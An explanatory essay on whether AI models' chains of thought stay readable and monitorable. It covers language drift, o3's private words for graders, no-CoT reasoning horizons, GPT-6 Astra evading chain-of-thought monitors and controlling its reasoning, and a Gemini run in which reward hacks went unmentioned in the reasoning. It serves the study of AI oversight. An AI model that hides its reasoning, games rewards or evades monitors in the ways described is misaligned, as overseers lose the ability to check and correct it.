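R1-Zero's chains of thought sometimes mixed English and Chinese, the two main languages of the text that its underlying model had learned from.

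For R1, the model meant for general use, DeepSeek made two changes. It first trained the model on thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human style. During reinforcement learning, it then added a reward for keeping to one language:

language reward = words in the target language / all words in the chain of thought

A chain of thought with 900 English words and 100 Chinese ones scores 0.9 on an English question. DeepSeek added this score to the reward for the answer, so getting the answer right still counted for much more than avoiding a few foreign words.

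*DeepSeek-R1* reports a test of the language reward on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model. Without the reward, the model mixed languages steadily more in its chains of thought as training went on. With it, the chains stayed in one language, and the model did about as well in mathematics and slightly worse in coding. This is good evidence that outcome-based reinforcement learning can cause drift. It is also evidence against a large gain in efficiency, because preventing the mixing should have hurt performance more if mixed language were a much better medium for reasoning. The loss might be larger for a larger model or a longer training run.

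Pressure to save tokens can't explain R1-Zero's language mixing either. DeepSeek didn't reward short answers, and the model's chains of thought grew much longer. Some of the added vocabulary was readable. Ten words about checking one's work, such as "wait", "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first and became frequent only after about 8,000 of the 10,400 rounds.

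The language reward depends only on which language each word belongs to, so an incoherent string of English words would receive the full reward.

### The vocabulary of o3

OpenAI's reasoning model o3, released in April 2025, sometimes drifted away from plain English in its written reasoning. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, published extracts from o3's chains of thought. One reads "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

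o3 used these words habitually. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) cites the finding that o3, when answering science questions, used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as it appears in ordinary human text. Such ratios are easy to misread because the word is so rare in human text. If people write "marinade" once in ten million words, o3 wrote it about once in 1,200.

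o3 also gave ordinary words new meanings. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI examined versions of the model from before its safety training. Early in reinforcement learning, the model rarely wrote "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and they increasingly referred to whatever might be grading or overseeing the model from outside the task. The researchers needed extensive manual reading to notice the change. A monitor that searched for the word "grader" would miss a model that was reasoning about the "scoreboard".

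The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5, which OpenAI released after o3, sometimes wrongly attributed METR's tests to organisations such as Redwood Research. OpenAI's researchers suggest that this may not have been a mistake, because the model seems to use "Redwood" for nearly anything related to AI safety or testing.

The nonsense and the new meanings may have come from different stages of training. A comment under the forum post *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites Bronson Schoen, who saw o3's reasoning at several stages while at Apollo. Schoen thinks the worst text most likely came from a later stage, in which OpenAI trained the model to imitate written examples of reasoning about its safety rules. If Schoen is right, o3's most famous gibberish is weak evidence about the effects of outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the words that changed meaning are better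 evidence.

### How much reasoning is illegible?

Published extracts can exaggerate the problem, because people tend to share the strangest ones. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, Jose (2025) compared 14 reasoning models, using an AI judge to score how much of their reasoning had no clear meaning. Apart from Claude, the models often wrote illegible reasoning followed by a readable answer, and their reasoning became less legible on harder questions.

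On Jose's scale, where a higher score means less legible text, R1-Zero averaged 4.59 and R1 averaged 4.30. QwQ-32B averaged 3.78, and smaller models trained to imitate R1 averaged about 3.3. DeepSeek's measures apparently made R1 only slightly more legible than R1-Zero, although they kept it to one language.

Jose then tested whether the illegible text was useful. When the models had to continue from only the legible parts of their reasoning, accuracy fell by 53%. But when Jose sampled many attempts at the same question, the more legible ones were no more or less likely to be right.

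Other researchers doubt the scores. Some who had read many of R1's chains found them almost always readable, and suspected that faulty hosting services had garbled the text. Jose disputed that faulty hosting could explain the results. Another reader looked at hundreds of chains from open models and found no similar gibberish.

Experiments that compare a model with the same model before training are more reliable. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), a second model scored the legibility of a model's reasoning. Training only for correct answers lowered the average score by 2.1 points, while training only for faithful reasoning raised it by 1.5. Both changes are small compared with the 94.1 scored by the paper's own method, which combines the two aims.

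Meta found a more serious problem while training a 32-billion-parameter coding model, which sometimes produced gibberish. According to *CWM* (2025), gibberish usually earns lower rewards, so it becomes rarer early in reinforcement learning. It can increase later if an attempt containing gibberish happens to succeed and training reinforces it, which happened especially in long software engineering tasks.

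Meta added a filter that discarded any attempt containing a token that was both rare in general and very unlikely in context. A token counted as rare if it was outside the 100,000 or so most common in a vocabulary of 128,256, and as unlikely if the model had given it a probability below about one in 950,000. The filter stopped the increase. It wouldn't catch a familiar word used in a new sense, such as "scoreboard", because the model would give that word a high probability.

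### Why models write strange text

If the efficiency argument is right, odd text packs more reasoning into fewer tokens, so removing it should hurt the model, and reasoning that contains more of it should work better. Jose's 53% drop fits the first prediction, but the repeated samples and Meta's finding that gibberish usually lowers rewards don't fit the second. A passage that repeats "illusions" several times also doesn't look like an attempt to save tokens.

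Another, simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy is that cutting pieces out of a chain leaves the model to continue from disjointed text unlike anything it saw in training. Jose made this point in a comment under 1a3orn's post, writing that the effect of losing useful tokens is hard to separate from that of the unfamiliar input.

Much of the strange text may be left over from training without helping the model reason. Training reinforces every token of a successful attempt, so if a model happens to repeat a word after some good reasoning, it learns the repetition along with the reasoning. 1a3orn compares this to an athlete who wins a few important games in red socks and then always wears them.

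Jose favours a version of this explanation in which the words carry no reasoning, but the model benefits from the forward passes it uses to write them. Deleting the words would then still lower accuracy somewhat.

An informal test supports the idea that the odd words o3 often uses in its reasoning, such as "disclaim" and "marinade", carry little meaning. When a user inserted these words into a request, o3 ignored them and did the task. When the user replaced them with other random words, o3 commented on the word salad, and its answer was visibly affected. Critics objected that a model may process a word in a user's message differently from the same word in its own reasoning.

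Text can also drift because nothing rewards keeping the language the same. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, produced this effect in a small model that turned structured descriptions of events into English sentences. The model could express each event in a longer or a shorter way, for example with or without an optional "that". When the researchers neither rewarded short sentences nor penalised departures from the model's original language, the model ended up always choosing the short form in some training runs and never choosing it in others, depending on the random numbers used in training.

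1a3orn argues that if drift like this were the whole explanation, keeping a model to plain language should not hurt its performance, and DeepSeek reported a small drop. But any extra reward gives training another target besides the right answer, so a slight drop in coding performance is weak evidence that mixing languages had been useful.

The new meanings of "watchers" and "scoreboard" look more like private shorthand. A model that often reasons about being graded could benefit from a regular name for the grader. One researcher compared o3's reasoning before safety training to personal notes in a shorthand that has evolved over years and that nobody else can read. This kind of change may be useful without shortening the text, since "scoreboard" is no shorter than "grader".

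1a3orn also thinks it unlikely that models write strangely to hide their thoughts. A model trying to hide something should write more obscurely in tests where people might be looking for misbehaviour. But o3 used "marinade" less in those tests than in science questions, at 6,943 times the ordinary rate compared with 8,344 times.

Another suggestion is that nonsense helps a model abandon an approach that isn't working, by separating the old ideas from the next attempt. In one extract, o3 repeated words in a loop, wrote "Ok I'm going insane", and then returned to the question. This could explain long bursts of nonsense, but not single words scattered through otherwise normal reasoning.

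Leftover text and undirected drift explain the gibberish better than efficiency does, but the words with new meanings may well have been useful. Neither kind of text has given a model the large advantage that Karpathy's remark implied.

### Is English the natural resting point?

In 2026, researchers on the forum LessWrong debated whether chains of thought would stay close to English if developers did nothing to keep them there.

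One writer examined the reasoning of DeepSeek-V3.2, an open model whose developer had penalised long answers and mixed languages. As its reasoning went on, the model dropped verbs, left out the spaces after commas and shortened the names in a puzzle about animals. Much of this shorthand saved no tokens, although it looks like a language evolving to save them. The model's abbreviation "Dg" takes two tokens, for example, while "Dog" takes one. One passage took 92 tokens in shorthand and 89 when the writer spelled out the words.

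The chains of thought occasionally included Chinese. In one, the model got a common phrase wrong by using a character that sounds the same as the correct one. People make this mistake when they type Chinese phonetically, which a language model doesn't do. The writer concluded that the model was imitating people's hurried notes, and that chains of thought could become much denser before they stopped being readable English.

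A researcher who had worked on the o3 studies replied that nobody was predicting a whole new language, and that gradual changes in what words mean would be enough for a monitor to lose track of them. The researcher also said that the clear English of other models proves little, because their developers may have trained the reasoning to be readable, deliberately or not. Anthropic, for example, had accidentally let the chain of thought influence rewards in several Claude models.

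Another participant objected that this argument could fit any result, because an illegible chain would confirm that models drift by default, while a legible one would only suggest that the developer had intervened. The participant also pointed out that o3 was much stranger than models from Google, xAI, DeepSeek and several other companies, and that some of those models had probably had more reinforcement learning.

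Published chains of thought can't settle the dispute while the developer keeps its training methods secret. New models may also pick up habits from the reasoning of older models they learn from. That could explain why GPT-5 used some of o3's odd words, and it could also keep Claude's reasoning clear without any new measures.

The training experiments are more informative. DeepSeek's smaller model and Meta's coding model both drifted when nothing prevented it, so not all models keep to English by default. But a simple reward or filter stopped the kind of drift each company was measuring. It is less clear whether such measures can stop gradual changes in meaning, which are much harder to detect automatically.

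### Rewards for shorter reasoning

Developers also shorten reasoning on purpose, to save money and time. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes many ways to do this with reinforcement learning. The simplest gives a short correct answer a higher reward than a long one. Other methods penalise length less on hard questions, or stop penalising it when accuracy falls.

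Meta used a temporary length penalty for mathematics and programming contests. At the start of training, a correct answer earned the full reward of 1 if it took no more than 8,000 tokens. Beyond that, the reward fell linearly to −1 at 64,000 tokens. Meta then gradually raised the 8,000-token threshold until the penalty disappeared. Meta describes no such penalty for software engineering, where gibberish was most likely to increase. This is another reason to doubt that pressure to be brief caused the gibberish.

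In *CLORE*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tried removing the useless parts of reasoning instead of only penalising length. A second model edits correct solutions, deleting repetition, illegible or irrelevant text, and anything written after the problem is solved. The first model then learns to prefer the edited versions. The table shows a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, with the average number of tokens in brackets. DAPO is a training method that penalises overlong answers.

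| Training | OlympiadBench | MATH500 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 38.0% (5,007) | 73.0% (2,600) | 29.4% (5,740) |
| Reward for correct answers | 42.1% (4,200) | 74.8% (2,138) | 33.0% (4,831) |
| The same, with edited solutions | 43.2% (3,245) | 76.8% (1,514) | 32.1% (4,084) |
| DAPO | 42.9% (3,333) | 76.8% (1,694) | 33.7% (3,941) |
| DAPO, with edited solutions | 42.9% (2,564) | 74.8% (1,231) | 30.0% (3,256) |

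The last method used roughly half as many tokens as the starting model and was at least as accurate on all three sets. The starting model had evidently been writing a lot it didn't need. But on AIME, the hardest set, adding edited solutions to DAPO lowered accuracy from 33.7% to 30.0%, so some of the deleted text may have been useful there.

Shorter reasoning can be easier to read when it leaves out repetition and nonsense. Cutting these also weakens the case for a special compressed language, since a model can use far fewer tokens and still write ordinary sentences.

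Too strong a penalty on length makes a model less accurate. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) found that a model could sometimes answer correctly with 90% less reasoning, but that accuracy collapsed once answers became too short for the model's ability.

Reports that shortening reasoning barely reduces accuracy can also make the method look more reliable than it is. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) rewards shorter answers only on easy questions, and reports much shorter responses with nearly unchanged performance. But the version of the model it reports was chosen because it had the shortest answers among those that had lost no more than one percentage point on a validation set. The result shows that training can produce much shorter answers with little loss in performance, but not that every training run will.

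Penalising length can also change grammar. In Clark and colleagues' experiment, even a small penalty made the model leave out an optional "that" almost every time, unless it was also trained to stay close to its original language. People vary their choice with the context, and tend to keep "that" when the next words are hard to predict. The model also began dropping "that" from phrases it hadn't been trained on, but the effect spread to only one of the four unrelated constructions tested.

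When the researchers also penalised departures from the original language, the shift was more gradual. Sentences that drop "that" are still readable, but the experiment shows that a reward for brevity can move writing away from human habits without anyone asking for a new style. The researchers suspect that similar pressures, together with rewards for right answers, make larger models' writing harder to follow.

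### Legibility in newer models

The newest models show no clear trend towards or away from readable reasoning. Andresen reports that OpenAI's chains of thought became progressively easier to read from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, and suspects that the company corrected the problem deliberately. But Apollo found that 0.55% of the reasoning tokens in the next coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5. The foreign words often made sense in context, but they were more common when the reasoning had broken down into loops.

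Clark and colleagues measured the difficulty of text that nine current models write for users, which is easier to obtain than their private reasoning. All nine used rare word combinations more often than human writers. They also more often described lifeless things doing what only living things can, as in "The whole conversation is eating its own tail". Claude Opus 5.5 was easier to read than its predecessor, Opus 5, in 19 of 21 comparisons. These results are only indirect evidence about chains of thought, because R1-Zero and o3 showed that a model's answers can stay clear while its reasoning drifts away from plain English.

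The companies behind many of the leading models show users only a summary of the reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, therefore collected 84,396 chains of thought from 12 open models working on mathematics, science and logic problems. They gave two much weaker models progressively longer parts of each correct chain and asked them to finish the problem. A chain scored well if it helped the weaker models reach the right answer, averaged over all the cutoff points.

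This test measures how much useful reasoning a model writes down, so a chain in plain English can still score poorly. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, solved the most problems (81%) and had the least repetitive chains, but they ranked second to last in helping the weaker models. More accurate models tended to write slightly less helpful chains, even after the researchers allowed for length. Kimi-K2-Thinking was an exception, with the most helpful chains and a tie for third in accuracy, but its chains were long-winded and very repetitive.

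Readers can also misjudge clear text. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) asked language models which steps in a chain of thought mattered most to the outcome. Capable models did better than a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score.

Conversely, oddly written reasoning can still be useful to a monitor. The comment on o3 under *OpenAI's myopia keeps causing alignment problems* cites a comparison in which o3 was more monitorable than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose reasoning is much cleaner. o3 evidently wrote down enough for a monitor to work with. By contrast, GPT-OSS-120B's chains of thought are concise but leave out steps that a weaker reader needs.

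## Reasoning that models no longer need to write down

Aschenbrenner didn't mention the problem of models needing to write down less of their reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B is a mild case, since it reasons in plain English but leaves out steps. By late 2026, OpenAI and the British government's AI testers were both measuring how much models can do without writing down their reasoning.

### Thinking in dots

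An early experiment showed that a model can reason with the help of meaningless text. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained a small transformer to decide whether any three items in a list added up to zero. On longer lists, it did poorly when it had to answer immediately but succeeded when a row of dots came before the answer.

The dots helped because the model runs a forward pass for each one and keeps the resulting hidden states. A list of 12 items contains 220 groups of three. Although a reader sees only dots, the passes for different dots can check different groups, and the final pass can use the results stored in the hidden states.

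Dots can't replace a chain of thought in general, though. Every dot is the same token whatever the model has worked out, so it carries no result from the late layers back to the early ones. A row of dots lets a model do more work in parallel but doesn't add sequential steps, so it wouldn't help with a long series of reshufflings in which each acts on the result of the last. The trick was also hard to learn, and Pfau and colleagues' model picked it up only when it also trained on written solutions whose steps didn't depend on one another.

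Commercial models at the time didn't seem to benefit from filler like this. By late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt had found that some newer ones did slightly better at mathematics when filler text came before an answer given without written reasoning.

### Measuring unwritten reasoning in minutes

A model's no-CoT capability is what it can do when it must answer without writing any reasoning. Ward and colleagues measure it as a time horizon, which is how long humans take to do the tasks that the model gets right half the time.

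Suppose the model is asked how many whole numbers from 1 to 200 are divisible by 3 or by 7, but not by both. A person with pencil and paper might count 66 multiples of 3 and 28 multiples of 7, notice that 9 numbers are on both lists, and calculate 66 + 28 − 2 × 9 = 76. That could take two or three minutes, but the model has to produce "76" straight away.

Ward and colleagues gave 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, questions from 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, general knowledge and other areas. For each model, they fitted a curve relating its success rate to the logarithm of the time a person needs to answer. The model's horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%. For example, a model that gets 80% of one-minute questions right, 50% of three-minute questions and 20% of nine-minute questions has a horizon of three minutes.

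The human times are the weakest part of the method. Some benchmarks came with measured times, and the researchers ran small trials for others, but Claude Opus 4.7 estimated the rest. As a check, they measured each question's difficulty by the fewest reasoning tokens OpenAI's o3-mini needed to answer it correctly in eight attempts.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of about three minutes, or about 1,500 of o3-mini's tokens. The horizon in minutes had doubled every 373 days since 2019, with an uncertainty range of 167 to 691 days. The horizon in tokens had doubled every 437 days. If the trend in minutes continued, models would reach about 7 minutes by 2028 and 25 minutes by 2030.

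Ward and colleagues think three minutes of reasoning might be enough for a model to decide whether to follow an instruction or judge whether it is being tested. They doubt it is enough for complex long-term planning, such as working out how to gain power or cooperate secretly with other copies of the model, but twenty-five minutes would allow much more.

These horizons measure what a model could do without writing, and some models write out their reasoning even when they don't need to. The estimates may be too low, because reasoning models rarely have to answer immediately and may do it badly at first. But some of the questions test recall more than reasoning.

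### Astra's forty minutes

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, estimated that GPT-6 Astra has a no-CoT horizon of about 30 minutes on mathematics problems. The estimate appears in OpenAI's system card for Astra, which reports the model's safety tests. The earlier GPT models in the comparison all scored far lower. Claude and Gemini were not included.

AISI warned that this figure may be inflated, because Astra may have seen the test problems or close copies of them during training and remembered some answers instead of working them out. AISI also had little time for the test. Outsiders can't easily repeat the test, because OpenAI doesn't offer the public a version of Astra with its reasoning turned off.

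In AISI's fuller report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, published on 2 December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues conclude that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". The technology desk of the Chinese site ifeng (凤凰网科技) reports the main figures in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without written steps, Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition mathematics student about 40 minutes. No earlier model that AISI tested had solved problems that would take such a student more than about 6 minutes.

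Going from 6 minutes to 40 is 2.7 doublings. That would take 2.8 years at the average pace Ward and colleagues found, or 15 months at the fastest pace in their uncertainty range. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and Astra in the same year. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different questions, but Astra's result is far above the earlier trend unless contamination explains most of it.

A 40-minute horizon doesn't mean that Astra can do any 40-minute job without writing out its reasoning. Competition problems are short to state and have a single answer, and students spend much of their time finding an approach that a well-trained model may recognise at once. Finding a bug in a large program could take a person just as long, but the model would have to open files and run tests, and a monitor could see those actions.

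### Less evidence in the text

A model that can reason without writing may still write all its reasoning down, so OpenAI also measured how much of Astra's misbehaviour three kinds of monitor caught. One saw only the input and the chain of thought, one saw the model's actions and outputs but no reasoning, and one saw everything.

The monitor that read only the chain of thought caught less with Astra than with earlier models. Much of the decline came from Astra writing fewer reasoning tokens, which gave the monitor less evidence. OpenAI's December 2025 study *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had already found that longer chains of thought are generally easier to monitor. The monitor that saw only actions did better with Astra than with earlier models.

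Astra's monitorability fell most in tests involving destructive actions, sabotage and health questions. On some other tests, it was nearly perfect or close to that of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under some test conditions, Astra could evade monitors that read only its chain of thought, but monitors that also saw its actions still worked reliably.

OpenAI also asked Astra to be easier to monitor, which didn't help. Asking it to be harder to monitor did lower the share of misbehaviour that the monitor caught. So a developer can't recover the missing reasoning just by telling the model to write it down.

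OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might eventually see Astra as the start of AGI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026). If Brockman is right, Astra complicates Aschenbrenner's safety plan. Aschenbrenner hoped that people could check the first AGIs by reading their reasoning, but Astra writes down less of its reasoning than its predecessor did.

### How well models control what they write

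A model might also deliberately leave something out of its chain of thought (CoT), where a monitor would otherwise see it. CoT controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about the form or content of its chain of thought. If a model can't avoid using a particular word in its reasoning when a user asks it to, it would probably also struggle to leave out a plan.

In March 2026, OpenAI reported reassuring results in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. OpenAI created more than 13,000 tasks by combining problems from five existing benchmarks with instructions on how to write the reasoning. A model might have to solve a science question while reasoning only in lowercase letters, avoiding certain words relevant to the problem, or adding a given word to every sentence. Each model was scored by how often its chain of thought followed the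 instructions.

The 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4% for controllability. They often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring their reasoning raised the scores only slightly. Larger models scored somewhat higher, but scores fell with longer reasoning and with reinforcement learning. OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, lost more than nine-tenths of its controllability while it trained on mathematics.

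OpenAI called low controllability "a feature, not a bug", but said it didn't know why scores were so low or whether they would stay low.

They didn't stay low for long. In September, Astra's system card reported the share of instructions that three models followed on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long:

| Model | Chains that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
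| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Control gets harder as reasoning gets longer, so it is fair in that respect to compare chains of similar length. But the comparison leaves out Astra's advantage of needing fewer tokens for the same problem, which means its chains are more often short enough to control. The March scores weren't restricted to one length, so the old maximum of 15.4% isn't directly comparable with 60.9%. Astra's lead over its two predecessors is too large for that to matter much.

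According to 凤凰网科技, AISI found that across developers, recent models were better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but still had great difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested only models explicitly instructed to leave content out, and gave no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use.

These tests can overstate the danger, because avoiding a word is easier than hiding a plan. A model told to avoid a word can use a synonym and reason exactly as before. The tests can also understate the danger, since a model might control its reasoning better when pursuing its own aims than when following an odd request from a user.

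### OpenAI's study of the causes

On 10 November 2026, OpenAI published a broader study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki and colleagues, 2026). It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect no-CoT capability and CoT controllability.

The pretraining result concerns perplexity, a measure of a model's error in predicting text:

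perplexity = 1 / (geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next)

If a model gives the next three tokens probabilities of 50%, 25% and 12.5%, the geometric mean is 25% and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Pachocki and colleagues found that base models (models with no training after pretraining) with lower perplexity were better at reasoning without a chain of thought.

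During pretraining, a model can't write notes before it predicts the next token. It has one forward pass to predict each token, even when the token names the murderer in a detective story or continues a proof. Getting better at predicting text therefore partly means getting better at reasoning without writing it down.

draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that base-model perplexity is strongly correlated with the no-CoT capability of the finished model, and asks all the leading companies to publish the relationship for their own models. A correlation like this can't show that perplexity itself is what matters. Bigger models usually have lower perplexity, but they also have more layers and know more facts, and each of these could help a model answer without writing. For a developer it makes little practical difference,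 because the improvements tend to come together. Lower perplexity is one of the main goals of pretraining, and no company has an obvious way to pursue it without also getting a model that needs to write less.

Some architectural changes also improved no-CoT reasoning in OpenAI's study, as the argument for looped transformers would predict.

By contrast, reinforcement learning and training on text written by earlier AI systems, which is increasingly common, could both increase CoT controllability. This is perhaps because a model that learns by imitating finished chains of thought comes to treat reasoning as one more kind of text to produce in a requested style. METR (2026) found that a little training to follow one set of instructions about reasoning raised models' compliance with a separate set by an average of 5.9 percentage points. The gain was still 5.0 points without the one type of instruction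 that closely matched the training.

The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March study, in which OLMo's controllability collapsed during training. The difference may be due to what the training rewarded. OLMo trained only on mathematics, where its reward did not depend on following instructions about style. Leading models also train on long tasks in which they follow detailed instructions, use tools and write to people and other AI systems. Those skills could also help them control their chain of thought. Unlike OLMo's, Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training.

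Pachocki and colleagues call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought. Eight months earlier, OpenAI had described its models' chains of thought as easy to monitor.

### Why Astra is harder to monitor

Pachocki gives several reasons in *An Alien Mind* for the decline of chain-of-thought monitoring. Models are increasingly able to reason without writing, and they have become better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with tool use and messages to people and other AI systems. OpenAI has to supervise many of those interactions, which makes it harder to leave the reasoning itself unsupervised.

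Google has measured what happens when training does put pressure on the reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the safety card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a small training run, separate from any released model, the rewards depended partly on the chain of thought. The model sometimes engaged in reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in the test instead of doing the task. The share of hacks that went unmentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. Signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. In a similar run where the rewards did not depend on the reasoning, the model mentioned its hacks about as often at the end as at the start.

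OpenAI says it put no direct pressure of this kind on Astra's chain of thought. That fits Korbak's explanation that the model is harder to monitor because it is more intelligent.

One commentator on the system card argues that a jump in intelligence isn't enough to explain the drop in monitorability, which is much larger than earlier trends predicted. Based on Astra's general ability, the commentator would have expected a no-CoT horizon of five to nine minutes. The largest drops also came in areas where a model might have a reason not to reveal its thoughts. The commentator suspects several causes, including Astra's reported recurrent depth and training data in which people discuss how AI companies read chains of thought. Models seem to know about this practice. 凤凰网科技 reports that Gemini 4 Argon wrote during a test that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

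A more innocent explanation for the pattern across tests is that some tasks need less writing than others. A model has to work through many steps to solve a hard mathematics problem, but not to take a destructive action. A monitor would then lose the most information about short, simple misbehaviour, whether or not the model was trying to hide anything.

The objection about the trend is harder to answer. A trend can break because one model's pretraining improved unusually fast, and the November study gives a good reason to expect such a model to do more reasoning without writing it down. But OpenAI's claim that more capable models are less monitorable explains the break only if this model improved enough to skip nearly three years of the trend. Contamination might account for part of the difference. Isolating the effect of the loops would require comparing Astra with an otherwise identical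 model without them, and OpenAI hasn't published such a comparison.

Greater capability is a weaker explanation for the rise in controllability. Cheng reported in October 2026 that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, still controlled its chain of thought better than any current one. Nobody had noticed because OpenAI's test didn't exist when Google released the model. If an older model can outscore Astra, controllability must depend heavily on how a developer trains a model. The November findings on reinforcement learning and model-generated data support this. This part of the decline may be easier to reverse, since a developer can change its training data and rewards without making its models less intelligent. OpenAI says it is investigating whether it can undo the increase in future training runs.

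The problem isn't confined to OpenAI. Google DeepMind has also acknowledged that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than earlier versions.

### Hard problems still need writing

Astra still depends on text for work too long to do in a single pass. OpenAI asked it to solve mathematics problems during another task without letting a monitor notice, and chose problems hard enough to need written steps. Astra solved them, but a monitor that saw all of its reasoning and actions caught it every time. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't conceal complex reasoning inside text that appears to be about something else. AISI also considers monitoring still useful where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning.

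These results offer limited comfort because the monitor knew to look for an unrelated mathematics problem, and real misbehaviour may not stand out so clearly. Most of the work in a harmful project can be ordinary technical reasoning that would look the same in a harmless one, and only the decision to misuse it would reveal the model's intent. Even a model that can do little reasoning without writing it down could make that decision in a few unwritten steps, while writing out thousands of tokens of technical work.

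Monitors that also examine actions can make up for some of the loss of written reasoning. In AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), monitorability covers everything an observer can use to tell what a system is doing, including its actions and outputs. Actions show what a model did, but they are a poor guide to why, and they can't easily show that it is deliberately underperforming.

The amount of written reasoning also depends on which tasks people give to models. Between GPT-2 and GPT-5.5, the no-CoT horizon doubled about once a year. METR had found that the length of software tasks models could complete with written reasoning doubled every 182 days, about twice as fast. At these rates, the no-CoT horizon grows about fourfold in two years, while the length of tasks models can complete with written reasoning grows about sixteenfold. So models needed less text for any given problem, but they relied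 on it more and more for the hardest problems they could solve. Astra's jump may have interrupted that pattern, but it hasn't removed the need for written reasoning.

For Aschenbrenner's forecast, this means that a model with an ordinary architecture could stop writing out its reasoning on any problem people can solve, however difficult, and still write at length about problems they can't. People could then read its reasoning only on problems they might not understand, and not on the ones where they could have checked it.

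A developer could try to make a model write down more of its reasoning than it needs to. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) describe a final stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for making the model's own output easier to predict. The method doesn't use a monitor, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy one. They tested it on three models whose chains had become harder to monitor, one of them because its reasoning had been compressed, and monitorability improved in all three.

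Such a reward can't guarantee that the model used the text to reach its answer. A model that can compute the answer in one pass could still write a chain that predicts it perfectly, much as Claude described carrying the 1 after adding 36 and 59 by a different method. The text could still help a monitor if it accurately showed what the model was about to do, but generating it would cost money even though the model didn't need it to reach the answer.

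## Whether developers will pay to keep reasoning readable

Generating text that a model doesn't need costs money. If someone finds a better way for models to reason in internal states, a developer that sticks to text will also give up the extra performance. Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that developers won't accept these losses for long. Several developers have said publicly that readable reasoning deserves protection, but there is no published case of a developer turning down a large gain to protect it.

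### Private and shared benefits

Suppose two developers have similar models. A developer that keeps its model's reasoning readable gains 2 points, because its staff can find faults and investigate incidents. Its rival also gains 2 points, because the rival learns from its findings and faces less risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. A developer that drops readable reasoning gains 3 points in performance.

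| | B keeps it | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps it | A 4, B 4 | A 2, B 5 |
| A drops it | A 5, B 2 | A 3, B 3 |

A and B each do better by dropping readable reasoning, whatever the other does. So both drop it and get 3 points each, although they would have had 4 each if both had kept it.

The outcome depends on how much performance each developer gains by dropping readable reasoning. If the gain is below 2 points, neither has a reason to drop it, because keeping it is worth more to them. Between 2 and 4 points, both drop it and end up worse off than if both had kept it. Above 4 points, both end up better off, though the public may not, because the table doesn't count public safety.

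In published experiments, the gains from hidden reasoning have been small, with looped models saving at most 18% of training computation. A developer might therefore keep reasoning readable out of self-interest. That incentive weakens when a model needs to write down less, because the developer learns less from its chain of thought and a smaller performance gain is enough to justify dropping it.

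For now, developers get a lot of use out of readable reasoning. Korbak and colleagues note that reading chains of thought can reveal that a test is broken, or that a model has a worrying goal it hasn't yet acted on. Micah Carroll of OpenAI expects monitorability to become a major bottleneck for responsible AI development quite soon. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), a commentary on the model's release, adds that irresponsible developers will run into the same bottleneck, because few people will want to use an unreliable system that nobody can check. But it predicts that companies will sacrifice too much readability by default, since much of the benefit goes to others.

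Rumours can also lead developers to drop readable reasoning. Suppose dropping it is worth only 1 point while the rival keeps it, but 3 points once the rival has dropped it, because customers would leave the weaker product. As long as B keeps it, A gets 4 points by keeping it and 3 by dropping it, so both can keep it. If A comes to believe that B has dropped it, A expects 2 points from keeping it and 3 from dropping it, and will drop it even if the belief is false. Pachocki wanted to prevent this kind of race when he responded to the story about Astra's recurrent depth.

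### What developers have undertaken

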